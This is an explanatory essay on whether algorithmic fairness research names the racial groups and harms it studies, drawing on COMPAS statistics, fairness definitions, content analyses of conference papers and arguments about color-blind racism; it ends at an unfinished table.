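# Naming Racial Groups and Harms in Algorithmic Fairness Research: Can the Field Correct Its Omissions?

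## What algorithmic fairness measures, and what it means to name a group

Algorithmic fairness is the research field that defines, measures and tries to reduce unjust differences in how automated systems treat people. These systems predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime, and banks, employers and courts act on the predictions. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers work in the field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2016 dispute over whether a criminal risk score called COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants "jumpstarted" the field's literature.

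Many papers since then have used terms such as "bias", "protected attributes" or "minorities" where the subject is racism against a particular group. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, describes a shift toward race-neutral language in a field motivated largely by concern about racism. The paper connects this shift with color-blind racism, the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's term for explanations that justify racial inequality without appearing to be about race. Critics of the omission think it weakens the research, but they disagree about the remedy. Some think researchers can repair the field by naming groups and harms, while others think the field's concepts and aims stand in the way. Much of the disagreement is about what the field's calculations can express.

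### A prediction, an outcome and a column for race

The simplest fairness study needs a table with one row per person and three columns. The first column holds the prediction, Ŷ ("Y-hat"), which is 1 if the system flagged the person and 0 if it did not. The second holds the outcome, Y, which is what the person went on to do, or at least what somebody recorded. The third holds the protected attribute, A, a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or morality restricts discrimination. The researcher splits the rows by A, calculates a rate for each group and compares the rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) lets A be 0 or 1 and states its definitions without saying which groups these values represent.

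COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared two Florida arrests. An 18-year-old Black woman with a few juvenile misdemeanors had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. A 41-year-old white man with armed robbery convictions had shoplifted tools of about the same value. COMPAS scored her 8 and him 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for a warehouse break-in.

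Race is not among the 137 questions behind the score, but the score can still reflect race because other variables can stand in for it. Hardt and colleagues call such stand-ins redundant encodings. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a risk score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy.

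Besides the two anecdotes, ProPublica's reporters published figures in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* for people whom Broward County, Florida, scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. Many later fairness papers reused these data. Y = 1 means a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. Ŷ = 1 means a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high. A is the race listed in the county sheriff's records. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that one of the journalists did not know how the county had classified people. Comparing only Black and white defendants also leaves out everyone the sheriff's office recorded as Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other.

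| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (the base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Medium or high score among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Low score among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| New arrest among people with a medium or high score (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

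### Three definitions of fairness, and why they collide

Demographic parity requires the system to flag both groups at the same rate. In symbols, where the upright bar means "among people for whom":

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

COMPAS is far from meeting this criterion, at 59% against 35%, but few people in the dispute wanted it to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds the criterion hard to justify for predicting reoffending and better suited to hiring or admissions, where an employer or college may want, or be legally required, to accept equal proportions of each group.

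Equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, require the system to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1

With y = 0, the equation compares false positive rates. The denominator is everyone with no new arrest, not everyone with a high score. Of 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a medium or high score; of 1,488 such white defendants, 349 did. With y = 1, the equation compares the share of rearrested people whom the system flagged, and equal shares mean equal false negative rates. COMPAS satisfies neither equality, and this was the core of ProPublica's case.

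Calibration concerns the meaning of the score itself. Writing S for the score, it requires that

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1), for every score s

so that a 7 goes with the same chance of a new arrest whether the person is Black or white. Northpointe's defense rested on a close relative, predictive parity, which makes the same comparison for everyone above a cut-off; the last row of the table shows the two groups roughly level. Chouldechova checked and found COMPAS approximately calibrated. Both sides had done their sums correctly.

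When base rates differ between groups, the three definitions generally cannot all hold. A calibrated score must be higher on average in the group with the higher rearrest rate, so a shared cut-off will usually flag a larger share of that group, which violates demographic parity. Unless the score is perfect, the cut-off also tends to flag a larger share of that group's members who will not be rearrested and miss a smaller share of those who will, so the error rates differ too.

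Chouldechova derives the clash between predictive parity and equal error rates from one identity. With p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates,

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a redesigned score had a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. With base rates of 51% and 39%, the false positive rates would have to be about 45% and 28%, however the software was designed. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem for scores that estimate probabilities. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, a score cannot be calibrated within each group and also give both groups the same average score among people with the outcome and the same average score among people without it. The theorem applies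 to human judges as well as algorithms.

The base rates in the table may be inaccurate even as counts of arrests. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data. Correcting the cut-off date lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the predictive values, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central comparison still holds.

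### One finding, three levels of naming

A researcher can report the COMPAS result in at least three ways.

1. By attribute: COMPAS is unfair with respect to race.
2. By group and harm: among people with no new arrest, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.
3. By cause: police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, and a score that learns from arrests carries that inequality into decisions about bail and prison.

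The equations above are written at the attribute level. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 leaves every equation unchanged, so "unfair with respect to race" would be just as true of a score that was unfair to white defendants. This symmetry is a strength in a theorem, but in a study of COMPAS it leaves out who was harmed.

*Machine Bias* named the group in its headline: "And it's biased against blacks." Naming the harm requires a further choice, because the same table also shows that white defendants who were arrested again had more often received low scores. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica stood by its numbers but described the difference as one of standpoint, in which a score that looks informative and even-handed to a judge looks otherwise to people it wrongly marked as future criminals. Chouldechova shows how the error could affect sentences. If a court gave the maximum sentence to everyone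 with a high score and the minimum to everyone else, the average gap between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend would equal the length of the sentencing range multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. On ProPublica's figures, with a twelve-month range, the Black defendants in this group would receive sentences about two and a half months longer on average. Longer criminal records do not account for the whole gap in errors. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

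Unlike claims at the other levels, a claim about causes needs evidence from outside the table. Hardt and colleagues call a fairness measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of prediction, outcome and attribute, as equalized odds does. They prove that no such measure can always distinguish between two situations with different causal structures, even where intuitions about fairness would differ between them.

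For COMPAS, that evidence concerns the gap between offending and arrest. According to official statistics that Chouldechova cites, US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people with Y = 0 probably did reoffend. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, comparing error rates may mislead. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offenses, where police go looking for violations. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) adds quantitative evidence that unequal arrest rates distort both the risk scores and researchers' tests of them.

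It is harder to say how much of the difference in rearrest rates comes from policing. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) separates two possible sources, different involvement in crime and different enforcement, and tests COMPAS under varying assumptions about how biased the arrest data are. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) go further in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Using causal methods on the same data, they conclude that race itself raises the scores and that models like COMPAS amplify the bias already in the data. They also note that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. This is a good reason to distrust the base rates, but it also means that no one can calculate exactly how much policing contributes to them. The causal claim is therefore better supported for drug arrests than for the overall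 rearrest rates of 51% and 39%.

A paper can meet one level without meeting those below it. *The Progression of Disparities* identifies unequal arrest rates as a cause, but its conclusion refers to "subpopulation level disparities" without naming the group.

### What "corrected within the field" can mean

Whether algorithmic fairness can repair the omission depends on what would have to change. The easiest change is to researchers' wording, since an author can replace "bias" with "racism against Black defendants" and still compute the same error rates.

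Changing a paper's methods requires more than changing its wording. *The Progression of Disparities* suggests that designers of risk scores might discount arrests for offenses such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest for the same act probably differs between groups. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to treat how race is recorded as a problem in its own right, instead of accepting the race column in a dataset as given. Either change would alter a paper's numbers, even if its wording stayed the same.

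The most far-reaching proposals would change the purpose of the research. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, proposes moving from "formal" to "substantive" algorithmic fairness, and starts from how algorithms could support equitable policy reform. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the debate about making algorithms fair "misses the mark" because an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people. A field that accepted this might no longer look much like algorithmic fairness, so people who agree about what is wrong with the field can disagree about whether it can correct the problem.

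There are four main positions in the debate. Watson-Daniels holds that explicit naming can correct the omission, and that researchers studying racism should call it racism and keep "bias" for broader work. Hanna and colleagues hold that naming must come with a structural account of race, because treating race as a fixed personal trait plays down the institutions that produce the inequality. Abolitionist critics doubt that the field can correct the omission at all; J. Khadijah Abdurahman, whom Hanna and colleagues quote, argues that studying algorithmic fairness sidesteps the problem that society puts human beings in cages in the first place. Defenders of general methods see value in research that names no group, because a theorem about groups called only 1 and 2, like the one Kleinberg and colleagues proved, applies to any two groups of people.

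## How often fairness papers name the people harmed

All four positions start from the claim that researchers often do not say whom a system harms. The evidence comes from content analyses, in which researchers code texts by fixed rules and count the results. One analysis covers algorithmic fairness, while others cover all of AI ethics or only research on language, and each has its own rule for what counts as naming somebody.

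### FAccT and AIES, 2018 to 2021

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analyzed 526 papers from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, the two main academic conferences on fairness, accountability and ethics in AI, from their founding in 2018 to 2021. They read the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion or discussion of each paper. Two people independently coded 91% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.9 on every measure. The coders evidently understood the rules in the same way, but the rules could still measure the wrong thing.

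The *concreteness* measure classifies a paper as concrete if it discusses ethics through an existing technology, specific people or a particular social setting, and as abstract if it uses universal principles, thought experiments or mathematical formulations without such context. A proof about groups called 0 and 1 would normally be abstract. There were 272 concrete papers and 254 abstract ones.

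The *disparity* measure records how much attention a paper gives to the unequal impact of algorithmic systems. A paper is "strong" if its main aim is to expose or tackle unequal impact, "medium" if it deals with unequal impact substantially (through protected attributes, for instance) but has another main aim, and "weak" if it mentions unequal impact, perhaps in passing. "Agnostic" papers mention no impact on individuals or groups. Partway through the work, the coders added "inadequate" for papers they judged naive about unequal impact or even hostile to equity.

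The *explicitness* measure applies only to papers with weak, medium or strong attention to disparity. A paper is explicit if it unambiguously names the groups, communities or demographics that suffer disproportionately, and implicit if it discusses harm without doing so.

| Attention to unequal impact | Papers | Share of all papers | Explicit | Implicit | Share explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
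| Agnostic | 213 | 40% | – | – | – |
| Weak | 164 | 31% | 60 | 104 | 37% |
| Medium | 88 | 17% | 67 | 21 | 76% |
| Strong | 47 | 9% | 42 | 5 | 89% |
| Inadequate | 14 | 3% | – | – | – |
| All | 526 | 100% | 169 | 130 | 57% |

In total, 169 papers were explicit and 130 implicit, so explicit papers made up 57% of those with an explicitness rating but only 32% of all 526. Birhane and colleagues point out that the high figure for strong papers is to be expected, since it is hard to write a whole paper about unequal impact without saying who suffers it. Weak papers account for 104 of the 130 implicit ones, and the other 26 are among the 135 papers with medium or strong attention. These figures suggest that papers leave out the group mostly when they touch on harm briefly, and that saying nothing about harm at all is more common than discussing it without naming the group.

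Some of the 40% of papers that mention no impact may have had no harmed group to name, because these conferences publish on AI ethics in general. A philosophy paper about a hypothetical superintelligence, for example, might not concern any particular group. Half of the AIES papers were agnostic in this sense, compared with a quarter of the FAccT papers.

A bigger problem is that a paper could count as explicit if it said a classifier was unfair with respect to race, without naming any racial group. The coders recorded the groups that each explicit paper mentioned. Of the ten most frequent entries, race (102 papers) and gender (89) were far ahead. The other eight came up in between 5 and 14 papers each: age, sex, class, religion, disability, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and "marginalized groups". Nine of the ten are attributes, and "marginalized groups" could mean almost anyone. Neither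 "Black people" nor "women" is on the list. Some of the 102 papers presumably did mention Black people, which the coders shortened to "race", but the published figures don't separate those papers from the ones that named only the attribute. The 32% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of papers that named an actual group in the passages the coders read. The true share is probably a good deal lower.

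The "inadequate" label involves more judgment than the others. Birhane and colleagues give two examples. In one, researchers worked with the Los Angeles city attorney's office to predict who is likely to be rearrested, so that social services can prepare help. Birhane and colleagues call the paper's discussion of equity healthy but find it too shallow about how the people arrested experience the institution. The other paper models the effects of affirmative action in college admissions, and its authors say they do not try to correct for historical forces. Coders with different politics might have rated both papers differently, but the category has only 14 papers, so this would hardly change the totals.

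### What researchers do with COMPAS

Birhane and colleagues also looked closely at papers that cite ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, one of the most frequent citations in their corpus, because a count of names cannot show how a paper treats a group after naming it. Many of these papers mentioned the investigation or its data only briefly before turning to fairer ways of predicting reoffending. Most did not discuss what reoffending means in a society that regards some people as more likely to offend than others. Many also did not discuss how the data came about, or whether a better prediction tool might do marginalized groups more harm than good.

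Birhane and colleagues' main example is *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen et al., 2021), which proposes a test for whether a classifier is fair and demonstrates it on the COMPAS data. Taskesen and colleagues warn that "vicious" inspectors could get hold of auditing tools. Birhane and colleagues object that this warning attributes the danger to bad individuals, when an auditor doing ordinary work in the criminal justice system can also contribute to racial violence.

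They also found better work. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* examines racial bias in the arrest data, although they would have liked it to trace the history of anti-Blackness (hostility to or devaluation of Black people in particular) in the policing of Memphis. Krafft and colleagues worked with community organizers and people who had experienced marginalization to design a toolkit for auditing AI systems.

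This conclusion rests on interpretation rather than a count. Birhane and colleagues list 14 papers as examples, but they do not report how many papers in the corpus use COMPAS or how many of those mention Black defendants. Those counts would be useful because COMPAS offers an unusually clear test of the omission. ProPublica's finding was about Black defendants, so an author who relies on it and writes only of a "protected attribute" has left out the group that ProPublica named.

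### A machine count of 69,290 abstracts

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) uses language models as coders, so its count covers far more papers. The corpus is the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programs between 2020 and 2025. About three quarters of the papers come from machine learning conferences, a fifth from language processing conferences, and only 2.5% from the three ethics conferences (FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO).

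A DeepSeek model classified every abstract as AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A later version of the model examined the 8,374 ethics and safety papers more closely and dropped those in which ethics or safety was only a minor concern, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each of these, it copied out the phrase that showed how the paper treated race, then rated race as central, substantial, incidental (only an attribute in a dataset) or absent.

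Race came up in 450 papers and was central or substantial in 254. Of these 254 race-focused papers, 137 (54%) referred only to unspecified racial or ethnic minorities. Seventy-seven papers, all of them ethics papers, named Black or African-diaspora communities, and 69 of these were race-focused. The rule for counting a name was fairly generous, since a reference to African American English also counted.

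The 77 papers make up 0.1% of the corpus and 1.8% of the ethics papers. But the ethics papers include 976 on privacy and surveillance and 190 on copyright, consent and the origins of data, and many of these had no racial group to name. If all 77 were among the 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination, they would make up 4.3% of those. Among the race-focused papers, 27% name Black communities.

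To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran samples through a model from another family, Gemma 4. The two models nearly always agreed on whether an abstract named Black communities (kappa 0.91), and Gemma confirmed the label on 96% of the race-focused papers. They agreed less on whether ethics or safety mattered enough to a paper to keep it in the study (kappa 0.46), so the denominators are less reliable than the counts of race. One author settled all 131 disagreements by reading the titles and abstracts, and sided with the original label in 96 cases (73%), including 30 of the 35 that concerned race. The original model made four mistakes about naming Black communities, all of them on papers that did name them.

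Silva and Oduro therefore call 77 a lower bound. Four errors are weak evidence for this, and nobody checked the papers on which both models might have made the same mistake. Still, correcting such errors would be unlikely to raise the figure from 2% to 20%.

A more serious limit is that the models were given only titles and abstracts. An abstract can mention "racial disparities" while the body of the paper reports results for Black patients. The count measures what authors choose to put forward, which matters because many readers stop at the abstract, but it doesn't measure what the full papers contain. The corpus also leaves out journals, workshops and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one might expect to find tests for racial bias. And because the models coded race only in ethics and safety papers, the count excludes any race-focused paper that was put in another class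 at the first stage.

### The zero for AI safety

None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. Eight mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Silva and Oduro see this as support for the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern Western idea of the human leaves some people out. But the count of zero depends heavily on their definition of safety.

They define AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They chose this narrow definition because leading AI companies use it in their safety frameworks to decide which risks call for action. They classify research on social bias in language models as ethics unless its authors treat bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They acknowledge that research on race therefore counts as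 ethics partly because of how they defined the categories.

The count of zero safety papers naming Black communities depends on how borderline papers were classified. *Rethinking AI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Becerra Sandoval and Jing, draws on the history of community-based road safety and names Black communities, but it counted as ethics. So did papers reporting that toxicity filters or alignment training, both safety measures, harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. The count would have been above zero if the rules had put even one such paper that names Black communities under safety.

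Nobody has measured how a broader definition of safety would change this result. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorted papers from some of the same conferences and counted robustness as safety. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of these safety papers in their own corpus, but only 27% were safety papers under the narrow definition. About 10% were in the ethics class and 63% were in the reliability and general classes, where the models did not code race. The zero therefore does not apply to AI safety in the broad sense.

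Another of their results depends less on the definition. The models separately recorded the words authors used to describe racial harm, whatever the class of the paper. Only 3 of the 254 race-focused abstracts used the language of safety, so researchers who study racial harm rarely present it as a safety problem. This result is little evidence of whether fairness researchers name Black people. The relevant figures for that question are the 77 and the 137.

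### Race and "bias" in research on language

Unlike the larger counts, work on language processing lets us compare research on race with research on bias in general. In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021) searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for papers containing "race", "racial" or "racism". They found 165 papers and kept 79 after reading them. Of the 165, 37 used "racism" or "racist" only as a label for abusive language, and 30 mentioned race only as motivation, related work or future work.

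Field and colleagues assumed that papers using euphemisms for race do not engage with it in any depth, and their search terms left such papers out. The 79 papers they found therefore cannot show how many authors avoid the word, but they do show which topics researchers connect with race. Abusive language accounts for 21 papers, and studies of society and social media for another 20. None concerns machine translation or coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Researchers had looked for bias in both tasks, but not for racial bias. A year earlier, Blodgett and colleagues had found 8 papers on bias in machine translation and 20 on bias in coreference resolution.

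Much of this research looked for gender bias. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from ten years of conferences on language, machine learning and fairness. Of these, 151 (80%) studied gender and 57 (30%) studied race or ethnicity, with some covering both. The review found 155 papers that did not define bias in words. Of those, 61 gave examples instead, and 94 treated bias purely as a mathematical quantity. Some researchers used gender as a stand-in for other kinds of bias, expecting their methods to carry over. Researchers often chose gender because large datasets with gender labels already existed.

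Authors who write "bias" may be avoiding the word "racism", but often they never studied race. Changing the word would not fix such a paper. Its authors would need different data and a different experiment.

Researchers can also drop groups before they start writing. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), an analysis of 280 experiments in 142 publications, reports that fairness researchers widely exclude minorities while preparing their data. A researcher who deletes everyone except Black and white defendants can still name both remaining groups correctly, so counting the groups named in a paper will not reveal the deletion.

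### Whether naming has become more common

*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) gives the broadest count of fairness research itself, covering 1,570 papers from computer science and law. It used titles and abstracts to judge whether each paper focused on a particular demographic group. To qualify, a paper had to address discrimination with specific historical or cultural roots; using race as a sensitive attribute in an experiment was not enough. Around 10% of the papers from 2023 qualified, compared with 2% to 6% from 2017 to 2019. Over the whole period, the figure was about 7% for computer science papers and higher for law papers.

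| Study | Papers | What the coders read | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | 526 on AI ethics, 2018–2021 | Abstract, introduction, conclusion or discussion | Any harmed group, or an attribute such as race | 32% |
| Lenders and Oloo | 1,570 on fairness, over about 15 years | Title and abstract | A focus on historically or culturally grounded discrimination against a group | About 10% in 2023 |
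| Ghosh and Wilson | 189 on AI bias, over ten years | Full paper | Race or ethnicity among the kinds of bias studied | 30% |
| Silva and Oduro | 4,226 on AI ethics, 2020–2025 | Title and abstract | Black or African-diaspora communities by name | 1.8% |

The drop in reported naming rates, from 32% around 2020 to 10% in 2023 and 2% by 2025, is an artifact of the studies' different counting rules. Silva and Oduro found that 43 of 1,708 papers (2.5%) at the three ethics conferences in their corpus name Black communities. Birhane and colleagues found a rate of 32% at two of the same conferences, and the two studies overlap in 2020 and 2021. The rates differ because Birhane and colleagues read introductions and conclusions and accepted any attribute, while Silva and Oduro had only abstracts and looked for one set of communities.

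Comparisons within a single study are safer, but their results are mixed. The rise that Lenders and Oloo found suggests improvement, and Birhane and colleagues' figures on attention to harm do too. The share of agnostic papers fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the combined share of medium and strong papers rose from 12% to 37%. The fall came from AIES, where the agnostic share dropped from 70% to 34%. At FAccT it rose from 12% to 22%, though the earlier figure is based on only 16 papers. The published results do not break explicitness down by year, so they don't show whether naming also increased.

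Silva and Oduro found that race-focused ethics papers increased from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 but stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research. The number of papers that name Black communities rose from 7 to 24, while their share fluctuated between 1.1% and 2.3% with no clear trend.

These results can both be true. Fairness researchers may be paying more attention to particular groups, such as women or people who face several kinds of discrimination at once, while the proportion who name Black people stays about the same. Lenders and Oloo found no papers on intersectional discrimination from before 2019 and 18 from 2022 and 2023 combined. The evidence suggests that naming Black people has not become more common, at least in abstracts and up to 2025.

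### What a low count can show

To show neglect, a study would have to estimate how many papers should have named a group, and none of these studies does. Authors have no particular reason to mention Black people when they write about caste in India or speech recognition for people who stutter, two topics in Ghosh and Wilson's corpus, or when they prove a result that holds for any two groups. Even in a paper about race, an author who has compared five racial groups may reasonably write "racial minorities" in a short abstract and give the details later.

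The figure for race-focused papers is the closest to the critics' complaint, because these papers are certainly about race. Of the 254, a little over half (137) do not identify in the abstract which people they mean. This is reasonable evidence of a habit, but it does not show how many researchers had one particular group in mind and avoided naming it.

Even papers that name the people harmed often leave out the social causes of the harm. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, gathered 91 papers on generative AI and Black communities, 62 of them from 2025. Because they selected papers about Black people, their collection cannot show how common such papers are. Black communities were the sole focus of 28 papers. Thirty papers gave no cause for the harm they described, and 55 attributed it to biased training data, generally without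 examining the social conditions that had made the data biased. Journalists and think tanks blamed systemic bias in 25 of the 28 news articles and reports that Smith and colleagues examined for comparison.

Researchers can name a group and still treat it badly. One of the 91 papers tested how language models give financial advice to speakers of African American English. According to Smith and colleagues, the paper's test sentences were exaggerated stereotypes of how Black people talk.

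## The view that explicit naming can correct the omission

Reformers ask for less than the field's other critics. They think fairness researchers already have most of the tools they need to study racism, but overlook it partly because of the words they choose. If that is right, researchers can correct much of the omission by stating whom a system harms and how. Watson-Daniels makes this argument about racism in particular, using a sociological theory to explain why researchers stop mentioning race.

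### The four frames of color-blind racism

In *Racism Without Racists*, Bonilla-Silva identifies four explanations that Americans often use to justify racial inequality. He calls them frames.

The first is abstract liberalism. People who use it appeal to principles such as equal opportunity and individual choice but leave out the history of who had the opportunities. Treating every applicant identically then sounds fair even where an institution long excluded Black people, and any attempt to make up for the exclusion looks like preferential treatment. In naturalization, people present inequality as natural. For example, they might attribute segregated neighborhoods to a natural wish to live among similar people and ignore the housing policies that kept Black families out. In cultural racism, people blame inequality on supposed failings in a group's culture rather than on biology, as in older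 forms of racism. People who minimize racism accept that it exists but think it no longer matters much in practice.

Arguments about COMPAS could use all four frames (these illustrations are not Watson-Daniels's). One person might defend a single cut-off for all defendants as equal treatment, without asking how the police produced the arrest records behind the scores. Another might take the rearrest rates of 51% and 39% as plain facts about Black and white people, or blame the difference on the culture of Black neighborhoods. A third might agree that police bias used to be serious and then analyze recent arrests as if it had ended. None of these people has to dislike Black people, because color-blind racism doesn't require racist intent. But a single cut-off has serious defenders. Spotting a frame shows that an argument has left out some history, but the argument could still be right.

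Watson-Daniels also distinguishes active color-blindness, where someone deliberately keeps race out of a decision, from passive color-blindness, where someone doesn't think about race. An author who writes "protected attribute" out of habit would be an example of the passive kind.

### From "racism" to "bias"

According to Watson-Daniels, the frames help explain why research questions drift. Researchers might start by asking how to stop a healthcare algorithm from discriminating against Black patients. The discussion then turns to whether an algorithm that takes race into account would be unfair to white patients, and the researchers have to defend the correction instead of working on it. Race-neutral wording probably makes this drift easier, because in a paper about groups 0 and 1, both groups seem to have the same claim to protection.

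Another example is "intersectionality". Black feminists and legal scholars developed the idea because Black women faced a form of discrimination that legal precedents about Black men and about white women did not capture. Watson-Daniels draws on Youjin Kong, who argues that fairness researchers mostly reduced it to comparing subgroups defined by both race and gender. They then worried whether anyone could compute rates for so many subgroups, and stopped discussing the systems of oppression the term referred to. Watson-Daniels is therefore asking for more than a better vocabulary, since researchers were already using this word without most of its meaning.

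Watson-Daniels's advice on wording is fairly modest. It asks researchers to write "racism" when that is the only kind of bias motivating a study, and to keep "bias" for broader work. A paper that opens with COMPAS and then measures only racial gaps would therefore have to name racism, while a paper proving a theorem about any two groups could keep "bias". Watson-Daniels also wants researchers to state what impact they intend their work to have.

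Watson-Daniels also asks researchers to pay attention to the lasting effects of past discrimination and to the experience of racial minorities, without assuming that every researcher from a minority is an expert on racism, and warns against equating race neutrality with scientific objectivity. Watson-Daniels intends all of this to happen inside the field. Researchers would translate a question about racism into one about algorithms, check what the translation lost, and restore it. Watson-Daniels sees the field's frequent self-criticism as part of this process and calls for courses and jobs that combine the two subjects.

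The weakest part of the argument is the claim that wording has shifted. Watson-Daniels gives no count of authors who replaced "racism" with "bias", and the content analyses of fairness and ethics papers don't measure this change either. The paper also offers a more innocent explanation, that the wording is general because the methods are. Each explanation could be true of some authors, and a reader usually can't tell which applies.

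The argument is also mainly about anti-Black racism in the United States. Watson-Daniels acknowledges this as a limitation but defends the choice by arguing that measures won for Black Americans, such as desegregation and affirmative action, later benefited other groups. That defense is about policy, and it gives no particular reason to expect that a paper naming Black people will help anyone else.

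### Which behavior harms whom, and why

Research on language technology had already produced a more general version of the proposal. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and Daumé, 2020) surveyed 146 papers that analyze "bias" in language processing systems. The papers' motivations were often vague or inconsistent and lacked an argument for why the system's behavior is wrong. Their techniques for measuring or reducing bias also fitted those motivations poorly. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* points out that, as a result, researchers working on the same task end up with different notions of bias, and so with different remedies.

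Blodgett and colleagues want authors to say which behaviors of a system are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. Following this advice, researchers writing about "bias in toxicity detection" might say that a filter labels harmless posts in African American English as abusive, that websites then delete the posts, and that this mostly affects Black users. They would add that it is wrong to silence people for the way they talk. "Why" here means the reason the behavior is wrong, not its cause, which the researchers might not know.

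Blodgett and colleagues ask for more than changes in wording. They ask researchers to center their work on the lived experience of the communities that a system affects and to rethink the power relations between those communities and technologists. An author can answer the four questions alone, but these other changes require working with other people.

### What a combined category hides

There is also a technical reason to be specific. In the following invented example, a system makes decisions about 1,000 people and gets some of the decisions wrong.

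| Group | People | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Asian | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| White | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Black and Asian combined ("non-white") | 200 | 35 | 17.5% |

A researcher who compares the system's error rate for non-white people, in this case Black and Asian people, with its error rate for white people finds a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Comparing only Black people with white people gives a gap of 20 points. The first figure is correct, but it understates the gap for Black people and obscures the fact that the system makes fewer mistakes about Asian people than about white people.

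The combined rate is a weighted average. With n for the number of people in a group and e for its error rate,

non-white error rate = (n_Black × e_Black + n_Asian × e_Asian) / (n_Black + n_Asian)

The result therefore depends on the racial makeup of the sample as well as on how the system treats each group. With 400 Asian people instead of 100, the combined error rate would be (30 + 20) / 500 = 10%, the same as the white rate. The gap would disappear, although the system would still be wrong about 30% of Black people. A company could make its product look fairer by testing it in a city with more Asian residents.

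Combining the groups can also lead to a bad remedy. With the original numbers, a developer could make the two rates equal by raising the white error rate to 17.5%, which would meet the target without helping any Black people.

The example is an argument for separating groups rather than naming them, since a table of groups called 1, 2 and 3 would show the 30% just as well. Names still matter before the calculation, when someone has to decide which groups to separate by thinking about whom the system is likely to harm. Afterward, readers need to know who group 1 is to compare the result with other studies or with what they know about the world. "Asian" is also a broad category and might hide differences within it.

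Researchers sometimes have a good reason to combine groups, because rates for small groups are unreliable. With 100 Black people, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 11 to 29 points. With only 20 Black people and the same error rates, it would run from about 0 to 40. Even then, researchers should probably report the separate rates, along with the uncertainty.

### A reporting standard

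The proposals and the example can be turned into a reporting standard with five entries, though neither Watson-Daniels nor Blodgett and colleagues set it out in this form.

| Entry | What authors would state | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
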